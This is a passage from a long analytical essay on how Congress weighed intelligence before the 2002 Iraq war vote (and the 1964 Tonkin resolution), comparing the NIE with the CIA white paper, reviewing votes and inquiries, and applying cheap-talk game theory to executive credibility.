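The White House released the NIE's key judgments in July 2003. *A comparison of the Key Judgements of the NIE Document*, an appendix to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, compares them with the unclassified version released nine months earlier, the CIA's *Iraq's Weapons of Mass Destruction Programs* (2002).

| Claim | Classified NIE | White paper |
|---|---|---|
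| Chemical stockpiles | "Little specific information"; probably at least 100 metric tons and possibly as much as 500, much of it added in the last year | Probably "a few hundred metric tons" |
| Aluminium tubes | Most agencies: meant for centrifuges. Energy Department: probably not part of the nuclear programme. State Department's intelligence bureau: most likely for artillery rockets | Most specialists: meant for centrifuges. "Some": probably for conventional weapons |
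| Unmanned aircraft | Probably meant to deliver biological agents. Air Force intelligence director: disagrees; their small size suggests reconnaissance | "Most analysts believe" they are probably meant to deliver biological agents |

On chemical weapons, the CIA dropped the admission that it knew little about the stockpile and changed a range that began at 100 tons to "a few hundred", although it gave the full range later. Elsewhere it conceded that specific information on many aspects of Iraq's programmes was "yet to be uncovered", and blamed Iraqi concealment. That wording would lead a reader to assume that more weapons were waiting to be found. The NIE had also blamed concealment, but it stated plainly that the agencies lacked the information.

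Iraq was trying to buy tens of thousands of high-strength aluminium tubes that might have served as rotors in gas centrifuges, which spin uranium gas to concentrate the isotope needed for a bomb. The Energy Department's technical experts concluded that the tubes were poorly suited to this, and the State Department's intelligence bureau accepted their judgment. The bureau added that Iraq was buying very large quantities, had tested the tubes in a way that didn't fit centrifuges, and had made unusually little effort to hide the purchases. The CIA acknowledged in its public white paper that "some" specialists doubted the tubes were meant for centrifuges. But a member of Congress who saw only that paper could not have known that they included the government's own centrifuge experts.

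The CIA also wrote that "all intelligence experts agree that Iraq is seeking nuclear weapons". This was defensible, since even the State Department's bureau thought Saddam wanted such weapons and was making at least a limited effort to get them. However, the CIA left out the bureau's statement that the evidence did not add up to a "compelling case" for a comprehensive nuclear programme. The Energy Department rejected the tubes as evidence but agreed with the CIA, on other grounds, that Iraq had restarted its programme.

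On the unmanned aircraft, the phrase "most analysts" at least suggested that some disagreed, but the CIA did not disclose that the dissenter was the Air Force, which had the main responsibility for analysing such aircraft. Even "most" was doubtful, because the Senate committee found that most analysts believed the aircraft were for conventional missions, according to Kerr (2004) in *Iraq Intelligence Failures*.

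The committee found one outright addition to the white paper, in a sentence about biological weapons. The agencies had written in the NIE that Iraq could deliver agents such as anthrax by bombs, missiles, aerial sprayers and covert operatives. In the white paper, someone added "including potentially against the US Homeland". A committee aide told the Los Angeles Times that neither Tenet nor Stuart Cohen, who had overseen the NIE, could say who had added it.

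Officials also removed phrases such as "we judge" and "we assess" from the white paper. This made its estimates look like facts. They told the committee's staff that they did this "purely for stylistic reasons", because "we" no longer fitted a paper that would speak for the whole government. This explanation is weak, because they could have named the intelligence agencies instead, and elsewhere in the paper they used the phrase "most analysts assess".

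Senator Jay Rockefeller, the committee's vice chairman, said in 2004 that the changes "broke all in one direction", towards a more dangerous picture. That is true of the doubts and dissents, but the CIA also left out several alarming claims. The agencies had written that there was an even chance Iraq had a smallpox weapon, that it probably had genetically engineered agents, and that its buyers had tried to get mapping software useful for targeting the United States. Publishing some of these claims might have exposed a source, and the CIA could argue that admitting how little it knew would help Saddam. But neither reason explains why it concealed that the Energy Department and the Air Force had dissented.

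Prados suspects that the Pentagon influenced the changes between the July draft and the final paper, because he found that they closely followed comments from the office of the under secretary of defence for policy. He concludes that the CIA rewrote the paper to suit the administration. The overlap is suggestive, but it doesn't establish who made each change or why, and the committee's staff were still trying to find out after a year.

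One of the most important false statements was the same in both versions. "Baghdad has chemical and biological weapons," the agencies wrote in the NIE, and the CIA repeated the words in the public version. Two CIA analysts later told the committee that the sentence should have begun with "we judge" or "we assess". But the agencies had "high confidence" in it, and a member of Congress who compared the two papers would have found no reason in them to doubt it.

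### When Saddam would use the weapons

Saddam might have had such weapons for years without using them against the United States, so members also needed to know what would lead him to use them. The agencies had addressed this in the NIE, but the CIA had left it out of the white paper. On 4 October Graham asked the agency to declassify the relevant paragraphs and part of a closed hearing held two days earlier. Tenet replied on 7 October, three days before the House voted, in *Letter to Senator Graham from CIA Director George J. Tenet* (2002). He explained that the CIA had not wanted to show Saddam how it expected him to behave.

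Tenet disclosed that Iraq "for now appears to be drawing a line short of" terrorist attacks on the United States. He added that if Saddam concluded he could no longer deter an American attack, he would probably become much less constrained, and might help Islamist terrorists carry out an attack with weapons of mass destruction as a last chance for revenge. In the closed hearing, Levin had asked a senior intelligence official how likely Saddam was to start an attack with such weapons if he did not feel threatened, and the official thought the likelihood was low in the foreseeable future. Levin then asked how likely Saddam was to use chemical or biological weapons if the United States attacked first and he believed he was finished. The official answered "Pretty high, in my view" to that question.

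On this view, a war meant to remove the danger was the event most likely to bring it about. *CIA Report Refutes Bush's Rhetoric*, in The Nation, reports that Graham read from the letter at a hearing on 8 October. According to Dawn, Tenet told the New York Times that there was "no inconsistency" between the CIA's views and the president's. He had some grounds for this, because he had also written that Saddam would become more likely to use the weapons as his arsenal grew. But the agencies had judged what Saddam was likely to do, while Bush had described a possibility. In a speech in Cincinnati on the evening of 7 October, Bush warned that Iraq "could decide on any given day" to give a chemical or biological weapon to terrorists.

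In the letter, Tenet declassified only part of what the agencies had written on the subject, leaving out two points from the NIE. The agencies had said they had "low confidence" in their ability to judge when Saddam would use the weapons and in their judgment about whether he would share them with al-Qaeda. They had also attributed his restraint to fear that exposure would give Washington a stronger cause for war.

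In the same letter, Tenet told senators that, according to "credible reporting", Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in making bombs and using poisons and gases. The main source for the claim about poisons and gases was a captured al-Qaeda trainer, Ibn al-Shaykh al-Libi. The Defense Intelligence Agency had warned in February 2002 that he was probably misleading his interrogators, according to documents Levin released in 2005. Tenet cautioned that the sources on al-Qaeda varied in reliability and that some were detainees, but did not pass on the warning about al-Libi. Al-Libi withdrew the story in 2004.

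### Who read the NIE

Every member of Congress could read the NIE, and so could aides with the necessary clearance, though NPR's *Graham* (2007) reported that Senator Hillary Clinton's senior staff had no access to it. In 2007, when several senators were running for president, The Hill's *Few senators read Iraq NIE report* tried to find out how many senators had read the NIE before the October 2002 vote. The paper contacted all 69 sitting senators who had voted, as well as former senators who had.

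Twenty-two senators, 14 Democrats and eight Republicans, said they had read the document. Another 38 said they had not read all of it or could not recall, and six declined to comment. Nine sitting senators and 21 former ones did not reply. These figures cover 96 of the 100 senators, and more than a third of those 96 gave no answer.

The survey's main weakness is that it depended on senators' memories almost five years after the vote, when the war was unpopular and admitting to not having read the NIE would have been embarrassing. Brooks Jackson, in *U.S. Intelligence on WMDs in Iraq*, suspects that the total of 22 is inflated for this reason. John Edwards, a member of the intelligence committee, told a campaign audience that he had read the NIE, then retracted the claim.

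Jackson also quotes a much lower figure from a 2004 Washington Post article. Aides responsible for guarding the document said that no more than six senators and a handful of representatives had read beyond the five-page summary. The Hill described the Post's source as a log that readers had to sign, but a spokeswoman for Rockefeller said no such record existed. A former senior intelligence staffer told The Hill that the number was certainly "less than 10".

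The lower figure is hard to reconcile with the accounts of the intelligence committee's Democrats. All but one recalled reading the NIE, which makes at least eight senators. Either some of them were mistaken or the aides missed people who had read it in other settings. Russ Feingold, for example, saw a draft during a closed hearing. Neither count is reliable enough to establish how many senators read the NIE, but nobody has produced evidence that most did.

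The key judgments at the front of the 92-page estimate included the dissents from Energy, State and the Air Force, so a senator could learn that the agencies disagreed without reading the rest. The doubts about chemical and biological weapons were further back. A State Department analyst told the Senate Intelligence Committee that the agencies had failed to make the key judgments reflect "what was in the back of the book", and that many readers never read beyond the key judgments. John Kerry, who voted for the war, told The Hill that he had read the summary and relied on briefings from senior officials for the rest. He would have seen the dispute over the tubes there, but little to make him doubt that Iraq had chemical weapons.

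### The resolution and the votes

In September, the White House sent Congress a draft resolution requesting power to use force against Iraq and to "restore international peace and security in the region", as the Congressional Research Service's *Iraq* (2002) describes. Members objected to the second part, which could have covered other countries, and House leaders agreed a narrower text with the White House on 2 October. The final law let the president use force as he determined to be necessary to defend the United States against "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" and to enforce the relevant UN Security Council resolutions.

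In the preamble to its 2002 Iraq resolution, Congress declared that Iraq was "continuing to possess and develop a significant chemical and biological weapons capability". As it had in the Tonkin resolution, Congress wrote the executive's account into law as fact but did not make the president's powers depend on that account being true.

In the Senate, Durbin proposed replacing "the continuing threat posed by Iraq" with "an imminent threat posed by Iraq's weapons of mass destruction". The president would then have needed to point to an imminent danger from those weapons before relying on that part of the law. The Senate rejected the change by 70 votes to 30. Robert Byrd of West Virginia proposed ending the authority after 12 months unless the president met certain conditions, and lost by 66 to 31. Congress repealed the law 23 years later.

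Other members wanted the United Nations to act first. Levin's version would have authorised force only after a new Security Council resolution, and it failed by 75 to 24. A similar proposal from John Spratt in the House failed by 270 to 155. Barbara Lee's proposal to rely on inspections and negotiation instead of force won 72 votes. The House, which had set aside 20 hours for debate, passed the resolution by 296 to 133, and the Senate adopted the same text by 77 to 23. Bush signed it on 16 October, five months before the invasion.

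### Why Graham voted no

Graham is the best-known example of a senator who turned against the war because of the NIE. He told NPR in June 2007, as Jackson records, that it was "pocked with dissent, conditions, [and] minority opinions" and that reading it had led him to vote no, but he had earlier given different reasons.

During the Senate debate, Bob Graham proposed an amendment that would have authorised force against Iraq and five terrorist groups, including Hamas and Hezbollah. He argued that the groups were a more immediate threat than Saddam, and he criticised the intelligence agencies for refusing to declassify reports about them, according to Israel National News. John McCain had announced that he would move to table the amendment, which would kill it without further debate (Congressional Record, *Authorization of the Use of United States Armed Forces Against Iraq* (2002)). The Senate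 tabled it by 88 to 10. Eleven months later, in a presidential primary debate excerpted in OnTheIssues' *Bob Graham War + Peace*, Graham said he had voted against the Iraq resolution because it was "the wrong war against the wrong enemy".

These explanations are compatible. A senator who saw how much dissent there was over the case against Iraq might well have decided that terrorists were the more urgent danger. But his amendment would have let Bush attack Iraq too, so doubts about the weapons were probably not his only reason in 2002, or even his main one. He gave the NIE a larger role in his 2007 account, when it was widely known to have been wrong.

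Feingold also voted no, though he accepted much of the intelligence. He told the Senate on 9 October that Iraq presented "a genuine threat", especially through its chemical, biological and potentially nuclear weapons. He was troubled that the administration kept changing its reasons for an invasion, citing al-Qaeda one day and weapons the next. Patrick Leahy told The Hill that what he read in the NIE was enough to make him vote no, while Pat Roberts of Kansas said the same document had convinced him that Saddam had the weapons. Joseph Biden, who said he had read it, voted yes.

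### Were the agencies wrong?

Three official US inquiries examined the intelligence or the way officials had used it. The Senate Intelligence Committee published a 511-page report in July 2004, a commission led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb reported to Bush in March 2005, and the Senate committee published a further report in June 2008. The first two dealt mainly with the intelligence agencies' own work.

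The Senate committee concluded in 2004 that the agencies' main judgments in the NIE "either overstated, or were not supported by, the underlying intelligence reporting", as Kerr quotes it. After UN inspectors left Iraq in 1998, the United States had no human sources there who knew about the suspected weapons programmes. The agencies relied on defectors, foreign intelligence services and old information from the inspectors. They also shared what the committee called "a collective presumption" that Iraq still had banned weapons, so they treated ambiguous evidence as proof and discounted contrary evidence.

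For example, analysts believed that Iraq was adding to its chemical weapons partly because they had seen tanker trucks at suspected storage sites. The trucks could have been decontamination vehicles, which would suggest that someone was moving chemical weapons, but they could also have been there in case of fire. Most of the evidence for mobile biological weapons plants came from unreliable defectors. The committee found that the CIA was wrong to claim that the aluminium tubes matched the dimensions of a 1950s centrifuge design. Information available at the time indicated that the tubes were for rockets.

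The committee accepted that an analyst could reasonably infer that Iraq had chemical and biological weapons, because Iraq had failed to account for its old stocks and was buying materials with both civilian and military uses. It faulted the agencies for stating as fact that Iraq "has" these weapons. Roberts, who chaired the committee by then, was harsher, calling the assessments "unreasonable and largely unsupported by the available evidence", according to the National Security Archive's *CIA Whites Out Controversial Estimate on Iraq Weapons* (2004).

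The Senate Intelligence Committee concluded that more time might have allowed analysts to correct some minor inaccuracies in the NIE, but would not have removed its fundamental flaws. Many of the analysts agreed that their main conclusions would have stayed the same, and much of the text came from papers the agencies had already written. The committee did criticise the agencies for waiting until senators asked for an NIE.

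The Silberman-Robb commission also blamed scarce information and poor analysis. Neither inquiry found that political pressure had changed the analysts' judgments, and every analyst the commission asked denied that it had. Three Democrats on the Senate committee disagreed, arguing in 2004 that officials had pressured analysts by making public claims before the NIE existed and by repeatedly sending them back to revise their work. Paul Pillar, a former national intelligence officer whom Prados cites, said that analysts would naturally be reluctant to admit that politics had shaped their papers, and that such influence is usually subtle.

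Pillar's point is a fair reason to discount the denials. But pressure from the Bush administration cannot be the whole explanation, because the agencies had titled their December 2000 assessment, issued the month before Bush took office, *Iraq: Steadily Pursuing WMD Capabilities*. In 2002 the State Department's intelligence bureau dissented about nuclear weapons but not about chemical and biological ones. The agencies seem to have believed what they told Congress about chemical and biological weapons.

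The CIA made it hard for outsiders to check any of this. In June 2004 it released a copy of the NIE in which only 14 of 93 pages had any text. It also initially blacked out about half of the Senate committee's report, according to news accounts that the National Security Archive cites. After a month of argument it reduced the blacked-out share to 16 per cent. A much fuller version of the NIE became public in March 2015, as Business Insider's *Here's the full version of the CIA's 2002 intelligence assessment on WMD* (2015) reported.

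### Did officials say more than the agencies did?

Even if Bush and Cheney repeated the agencies' mistakes in good faith, they could still have exaggerated what the agencies believed. In 2004, the Senate committee put off the question of whether they had, and the Silberman-Robb commission did not take it up. The committee answered it in June 2008, after Democrats had won control of the Senate and Rockefeller had become chairman. Its staff compared five major speeches by Bush, Cheney and Secretary of State Colin Powell, from August 2002 to February 2003, with the intelligence that had circulated inside the government.

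According to Prados's summary of the report, the intelligence supported most of what officials said about Iraq's weapons, but they presented it as more certain than it was and did not mention disagreements among the experts. The committee found that officials' statements about Saddam's intentions contradicted the intelligence and that nothing in it supported their claims of an alliance between Iraq and terrorists. It also found that they ignored the agencies' concerns when they spoke optimistically about Iraq after the war.

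For example, in his broadcast of 8 September, which was not among the five speeches, Cheney claimed "absolute certainty" that Iraq was buying equipment to enrich uranium. The Energy Department's experts thought the tubes were probably for something else, so he was wrong to state a disputed judgment as fact. The NIE cannot have misled him, because the agencies had not yet begun it. He was not necessarily lying, since he may have felt certain himself.

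The claim about training al-Qaeda is less clear. Bush told his audience in Cincinnati "we've learned" that Iraq had trained al-Qaeda members in bomb-making, poisons and gases. The committee found that the intelligence did not support this, and Bush sounded too sure, going beyond what the Defense Intelligence Agency believed about al-Libi. But that same day Tenet, the director of central intelligence, sent the Senate an only slightly weaker version of the claim and called the reporting behind it credible.

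Republicans on the committee objected that the staff had based the 2008 report only on finished intelligence reports, although senior officials saw a wider range of material, and that the majority had excluded Republicans from the drafting. They also complained that the committee had not tested similar statements by Democrats, including Rockefeller. Prados replies that Democrats were repeating what the administration had told them. His reply is only partly right, because members of the intelligence committee had access to the NIE and could have mentioned its dissents. But the Republican complaint does not rebut the finding that Bush, Cheney and Powell left those dissents out.

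Bush defended himself in November 2005 by saying that the Democrats who had voted for the war had "access to the same intelligence". They had access to the NIE, but not to the President's Daily Brief or to the analysts who briefed him six days a week. Two days later the White House's *Setting the Record Straight* (2005) answered this objection by arguing that the Brief had been more "problematic" than the NIE. If so, a member of Congress who read the NIE carefully may have had a better account of the agencies' doubts than the president got from the Brief. But most of the public debate relied on the white paper and the speeches, because members could not openly discuss the rest of the NIE.

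## Why did members accept what they were told?

Only two members of Congress voted against the Tonkin resolution in 1964. In 2002, 156 voted against the Iraq resolution, but it passed both chambers comfortably. People usually explain these votes in one of three ways: officials deceived members, members and officials made the same mistake, or members had reasons not to look closely. Those reasons include an approaching election, fear of blame for a later attack, party loyalty and the effort of reading classified material. All three explanations can be true of the same member. A senator might have been lied to about one thing, been told something else that officials wrongly believed, and been too busy campaigning to check either.

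### Deception

Officials deceived Congress in 1964, most clearly when McNamara denied that the Navy had any part in the South Vietnamese raids. But Morse and Humphrey had both brought up the raids, so other senators had reason to wonder about provocation. Deception explains less about why members accepted the report of an attack on 4 August, because Johnson and McNamara most likely believed it themselves. Still, they withheld Herrick's doubts, and disclosing those might have persuaded some senators to wait.

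The political scientist John Schuessler argues in *Deceit on the Road to War* (2015) that presidents mislead the public about war because, in a democracy, they need its consent. He counts spin and concealment as deception, as well as lies. In his account, presidents who expect a war to be contentious shift blame, making it look as if the enemy forced them to fight when they had already chosen to. Presidents who expect a war to be easy and fairly popular oversell it by exaggerating the danger. Schuessler argues that Johnson mainly shifted blame, using a series of attacks as grounds to escalate in Vietnam while denying that his policy had changed. He argues that Bush mainly oversold the threat from Iraq, and was much more open about wanting to remove Saddam. McAllister, Caverley and colleagues debate the book with Schuessler in *Roundtable 9-21* (2017).

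The Tonkin vote fits this account only in part. The administration had a draft resolution ready before the incident, but on 4 August McNamara was still asking whether the attack had happened, which suggests he wasn't inventing a pretext. The historian David Greenberg, one of the reviewers, doubts that anyone can tell whether Johnson's deceptions increased support for escalation or existing support encouraged him to escalate. If most senators were already inclined to back the president, he might have won the vote without deceiving them. Greenberg adds that Schuessler studied only American wars that went ahead, and left out cases such as Barack Obama's retreat from bombing Syria in 2013. Another reviewer, Jonathan Caverley, thinks leaders deceive the public before every war. If so, deception can't explain why Congress resists some presidents and not others. Schuessler concedes that deception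 is hard to measure, but replies that presidents differ in how openly they admit they intend to fight.

For Iraq, the fullest case that officials misled the country comes from Kaufmann (2004), in *Threat Inflation and the Failure of the Marketplace of Ideas*. Threat inflation means presenting a danger as larger, nearer or more certain than the evidence supports, and Kaufmann gives four signs of it:

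- claims that go beyond what disinterested experts would find plausible
- worst-case claims on a whole range of questions that have little to do with each other
- a lower standard of proof for alarming evidence than for reassuring evidence
- circular arguments, such as citing Saddam's hostility as proof of his weapons and the weapons as proof of his hostility

He finds all four in the administration's case. One of his examples concerns Hussein Kamel, a general who had run Iraq's weapons programmes and defected in 1995. Officials cited what Kamel told UN inspectors about Iraq's earlier lies, but did not release his statement that Iraq had destroyed its biological weapons after the 1991 war.

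Kaufmann gives several reasons why the exaggeration of the Iraqi threat worked. The White House controlled what intelligence the public saw, and kept forty caveats and dissents secret before the October vote. People trusted the president more than independent critics on national security. The press, outside experts and the opposition party did little to correct him, and the attacks of September 11 had made the public less sceptical.

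The remaining reason is that the administration changed the question. For a decade the debate had been about whether the United States could contain Iraq within its region, and most experts thought it could. In 2002 officials asked instead whether Saddam could be deterred from attacking Americans at home. Many Democrats who had supported containment were not prepared to risk that deterrence would fail, so the party split. Kaufmann points out that this kind of manoeuvre can succeed even when its targets understand it. A senator may see that the president has changed the question and still think the new one matters more.

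Kaufmann's argument explains the public's acceptance better than Congress's. Members could read the forty caveats, and some did. He writes that none of the more than 30 senators and 100 representatives at hearings between July and October questioned the claims about Saddam's intentions or the nuclear threat, but his list of hearings omits the closed one where Levin drew out the view that Saddam was unlikely to attack unprovoked. Kaufmann also denies that the errors came from mistakes by the intelligence agencies. That position is hard to defend for chemical and biological weapons after the Senate committee's report of July 2004.

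*Militarized Patriotism* (2007), an article in *Security Studies*, disputes Kaufmann's list of causes. It argues that neither the president's powers nor public fear after September 11 explains what happened, and puts more weight on the silence of the war's opponents in early 2002. Kaufmann warns against generalising from one case. Cavanaugh (2007), in *From the "Red Juggernaut" to Iraqi WMD*, compares Iraq with the escalation in Vietnam and early estimates of the Soviet threat. The comparison shows that Iraq was not unique, but it is limited to cases of threat inflation, so it can't establish how often threat inflation fails.

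### A shared mistake

Robert Jervis, a political scientist who studied intelligence failures, offers a less sinister explanation. A Shepherd Express review quotes his conclusion that "what people saw in the evidence was strongly influenced by their expectations and needs." In 2002, people expected that Saddam, who had once had chemical weapons and had obstructed inspectors, still had something to hide. According to The Wilson Quarterly's *The Limits of Intelligence*, Jervis thinks presidents need clear answers because they must sell their policies, and because they sleep better if they believe one policy is plainly better than the rest. A senator about to vote on a war presumably feels some of the same pressure.

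The mistake about Iraq's weapons was widespread. *The Credible Executive* (Posner and Vermeule 2007) notes that foreign governments largely agreed that Saddam had, or probably had, weapons of mass destruction. *Reports, politics, and intelligence failures* (2006) records official investigations of the failure in three countries. Some members of Congress who had looked into the matter made the same mistake. Dianne Feinstein, who sat on the intelligence committee, recalled in 2004 that the intelligence had been "very conclusive" about chemical and biological weapons. Gordon Smith, a Republican from Oregon, told the Los Angeles Times (*Some in Congress Rethinking War Vote Based on False Data*) that he had attended briefings, read the findings and then voted for military action "without reservations". The agencies believed what they told members about these weapons, so extra diligence would not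 have helped much.

But the foreign governments that believed in Saddam's weapons mostly refused to support an invasion. A member who voted for war usually had to accept a further claim, that Saddam might use the weapons against Americans or give them to terrorists. The American intelligence agencies thought he was unlikely to do either unless the United States invaded, and members could have learned this from Tenet's letter. Paul Pillar, the former intelligence officer, argues that if Bush had read the agencies' report, he would have seen his case "stood on its head", according to the Duck of Minerva blog post *Politics, Intelligence, and Academic Analysis* (2012).

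E-International Relations' *Why Did ‘Intelligence’ Fail Britain and America in Iraq* quotes Jervis's view that the administration had already decided on its policy and that new information would not have changed it. He does not claim that the mistake caused the war. Bush and his advisers may have already made up their minds, but Congress had not, and undecided members could have relied heavily on the false belief about weapons.

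In 1964 officials and members shared a mistake about 4 August, but only officials knew of Herrick's doubts.

### Reasons not to look

Members in 2002 had several reasons not to read the National Intelligence Estimate. According to the fact-checking site PolitiFact, they had to go to a secure room in the Capitol to see it, and administration officials were already briefing them frequently. Hillary Clinton later said that she had been "fully briefed by the people who wrote that". A briefing is quicker than reading a 92-page document and lets a senator ask questions, but the official giving it chooses what to emphasise. FPRI's *Fixing the Facts or Missing the Mark* (2011), an essay about relations between analysts and policymakers, says that even a perfect estimate "is useless until it finds a receptive reader", which applies equally to legislators.

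Congress voted on the Iraq war less than a month before the 2002 midterm elections. PolitiFact reports that some members feared voters would call them unpatriotic for opposing a popular president, while others worried that refusing him would leave the country open to another attack. A senator who voted no could be blamed personally if an attack followed, whereas one who voted yes could share the blame for faulty intelligence with the president, the agencies and most of her colleagues. Members also remembered 1991, when, as Posner and Vermeule note, opposing the short and successful Gulf War became a political liability.

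Ambition and party loyalty probably mattered too. Richard Gephardt, the Democratic leader in the House and a possible presidential candidate, blocked a bipartisan bill that would have given Bush much narrower authority, which Greenberg attributes to political opportunism. Only one of the 49 Republican senators and six House Republicans voted no, which looks like party loyalty, although many Republicans may simply have agreed with Bush. In the House, 126 Democrats voted no, but party loyalty cannot explain why 29 of the 50 Democratic senators voted yes.

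Nobody can measure these motives directly, since few politicians will say they voted for a war to protect their seats. The best evidence that politics affected how closely members examined the case for war is that so few read the National Intelligence Estimate, which senators themselves had demanded. Some senators who said they had read it still voted for the war.

Members in 1964 had no such document to avoid, but they faced an election in November and chose to hurry. Fulbright turned down Nelson's amendment because he wanted to avoid a delay. Party loyalty may have led him to trust Johnson's intentions, but it can't explain the vote as a whole. No Republican voted against the Democratic president's resolution, and the only two members who did, Morse and Gruening, were Democrats.

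### What a self-interested report is worth

A sensible legislator knows that a president who wants a war has a motive to exaggerate, but she would usually be wrong to ignore whatever he says. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed why, using a model in which a sender knows something that a receiver does not. The sender gives a report, and the receiver then takes an action that affects them both. Economists call this "cheap talk" because every message is equally easy to send and the receiver cannot verify any of them.

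Suppose threats run from 0 to 100, with every level equally likely. Parliament wants its response to match the threat exactly, but the defence minister always wants a response ten points stronger. If parliament took her figures at face value, she would add ten to each. Once parliament learned to subtract ten, she would add twenty, and her exact figures would soon be meaningless.

A vaguer report can still be believed. Say the minister calls any threat below 30 "low" and any threat above it "high". Parliament responds to a "low" report with 15 and to a "high" one with 65, the middle of each range. When the threat is exactly 30, the minister would like a response of 40, which is 25 points from either, so she has no preference. She prefers the weaker response when the threat is below 30 and the stronger one when it is above 30, so she has no reason to misreport. Parliament can therefore believe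 her, but it learns only which range the threat is in.

As the minister's preferences move closer to parliament's, she can credibly tell it more. If she wants only five extra points, three levels of warning can be credible, with breaks at about 13 and 47. If she wants 25 extra points or more, no division is credible, so her report carries no information. Sobel and Crawford proved more generally that, under certain assumptions, the closer the two sides' preferences are, the better the receiver does in the most informative outcome they can sustain. Laboratory subjects behave roughly this way. *An experimental study of strategic information transmission* found that messages became less informative as the players' interests diverged.

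In what game theorists call a "babbling" equilibrium, messages carry no information. Wolitzky (2024), in *Lecture 4*, notes that cheap talk always has such an equilibrium, and that no informative one exists if the sender wants the same action whatever the facts. A president determined to invade would be in that position. Most presidents care at least somewhat about the facts, because voters punish leaders for losing wars and a president gains little from an expensive campaign against a harmless country. Because these interests overlap with the legislature's, even a known hawk's report carries some information.

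The model leaves out two features of real politics. Officials who lie to Congress can lose their reputations if anyone finds out, and officials can mislead members by withholding information instead of lying. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a second family of models, in which the sender can withhold information but cannot lie, and treats the two families as opposite ends of a range. The dispute over the aluminium tubes was closer to this second family, because officials left out who the dissenters were, and a wary member would have asked what was missing.

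### A worked example

The numbers in this example are also invented. Before hearing anything, a legislature thinks there is a 0.7 probability that a threat is real. The executive always reports a real threat. When there is no threat, half the time it reports one anyway, and otherwise it reports nothing.

In 100 such crises, the threat would be real in 70, and the executive would report all of them. It would also falsely report a threat in 15 of the other 30. The legislature would therefore hear 85 reports, 70 of them true, so after hearing one it should assign a probability of 70/85, or about 0.82, to the threat being real. If the executive reported a threat every time, 70 of the 100 reports would be true, and the legislature's probability would stay at 0.7, the same as before it heard the report.

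Suppose someone checks each report and exposes 80 per cent of the false ones without rejecting any true ones. That leaves three of the 15 false reports and all 70 true ones, so belief in a remaining report rises to 70/73, or about 0.96.

| The executive's behaviour when there is no threat | False reports that reach the vote, per 100 crises | Belief in a report |
|---|---|---|
| Reports one half the time, no check | 15 | 0.82 |
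| Always reports one, no check | 30 | 0.70 |
| Reports one half the time, with a check | 3 | 0.96 |
| Always reports one, with a check | 6 | 0.92 |

With a check, even the executive that always reports a threat is more believable than the better-behaved one without a check.

The calculation is the same whether false reports are lies or mistakes, but a real check might catch one and not the other. Someone comparing McNamara's testimony with the Navy's files could have caught his false denial about the raids. The same person would have found the reported attack of 4 August confirmed in the NSA's finished summaries. Once a check exists, the executive might also give fewer false reports for fear of exposure, but its reports could instead become less informative. Moreno de Barreda (2010), in *Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information*, found that this may happen to an expert's report when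 the listener has some information of its own.

Better information helps a member only if it could change her vote. A member who would authorise force whenever the probability is above 0.6 votes yes in every row of the table, so a check makes no difference to her. A member who wants to be 90 per cent sure votes no on an unchecked report and yes on one that survives a check. A senator who would vote yes at any probability because he fears the voters gains nothing by going to the secure room to read the evidence. Making the evidence easier to read would not change much for such members.

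### How an executive can make itself credible

Posner and Vermeule are concerned that Congress will refuse to believe a president who is telling the truth, whereas most writing on executive power is about legislatures that trust a president too much. An honest president and a dishonest one can make the same speech about a secret threat, so Congress cannot tell them apart by words alone. To be believed, the honest president has to do something that a dishonest one would lose too much by doing.

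They suggest that a president can appoint members of the other party, adopt policies that his own party dislikes, set up independent commissions inside the executive, act only with other countries, make his decision-making more transparent, or accept strict liability for abuses. All these measures are convincing because they require the president to give up some control. Franklin Roosevelt put the Republicans Henry Stimson and Frank Knox in charge of the War and Navy departments, where both had inside information and could have raised the alarm if he had misused his powers. Harry Truman, who needed support for rebuilding and defending Western Europe, worked with the Republican senator Arthur Vandenberg, whose endorsement carried weight because he had been an isolationist. In return, Truman had to consult the Republicans and let them influence his policy.

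The votes on the two Iraq wars do not fit this theory well. In 1991 George H. W. Bush had United Nations approval and military help from many countries, and anyone could see that Iraq had invaded Kuwait. Congress authorised force only narrowly, by 250 to 183 in the House and 52 to 47 in the Senate. In 2002 George W. Bush had little foreign support and his claims were about hidden weapons, yet he won much more easily. Posner and Vermeule acknowledge the irony and explain it by the low cost of the first war and the political damage to those who had opposed it. Their explanation implies that fear of blame influenced members more than the president's credibility did.

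They also doubt that Congress can monitor the executive well enough to solve the problem. In the mid-2000s Congress had about 30,000 staff to watch an executive branch with about 2.6 million civilian employees and nearly 1.4 million people in uniform. They expect the least scrutiny when one party controls both branches, which is also when Congress tends to delegate most. In 1964 Democrats held the presidency and both chambers. In 2002, however, Democrats controlled the Senate. Their demands produced the NIE, but the resolution still passed there by a wide margin.

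Congress can have more leverage than this suggests. Huq (2012), reviewing a later book by the same two authors, describes a meeting during the financial crisis in September 2008, after officials had run out of legal authority to act alone. Treasury Secretary Henry Paulson got down on one knee and pleaded with the House speaker, Nancy Pelosi, for legislation. When the executive needs a new law that badly, members can ask for evidence before they vote. They have less leverage over a president who believes, as Johnson and both Bushes did, that he may use force without their approval.

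Most of the measures on the list show that a president means well, but he can still be wrong. However many Republicans Johnson had consulted on 4 August, they would probably have believed the NSA's translation too if they had read nothing else. Openness is the measure most likely to have helped, because members would have seen Herrick's cable.

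## Would more time or better information have changed the votes?

Other votes on war offer some evidence of whether more time or better information would have changed the votes of 1964 and 2002, though the circumstances differed too much for a clean comparison. When Congress voted in January 1991, it had had five months to consider Iraq's occupation of Kuwait. The British House of Commons voted on Iraq in March 2003, five months after Congress did, when UN weapons inspectors were back in the country. When the Commons voted on Syria in August 2013, members knew that the case against Iraq had been wrong.

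### The Gulf War vote of 1991

Iraq invaded Kuwait on 2 August 1990. George H. W. Bush sent troops to defend Saudi Arabia, and the United Nations imposed an embargo on Iraq. On 8 November Bush announced that he would double the American force to 430,000 so that it could attack. He had not consulted Congress, and George Mitchell, the Democratic majority leader, complained about this in a Senate speech (Congressional Record, 1991). At the end of November the UN Security Council authorised force if Iraq had not left Kuwait by 15 January.

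Senators held public hearings on sanctions that week, and two retired chairmen of the Joint Chiefs of Staff advised them to wait. The Washington Institute, a research group, objected that the hearings were already out of date, because the Security Council was about to find that sanctions alone could not free Kuwait. Both chambers began a three-day debate on 10 January.

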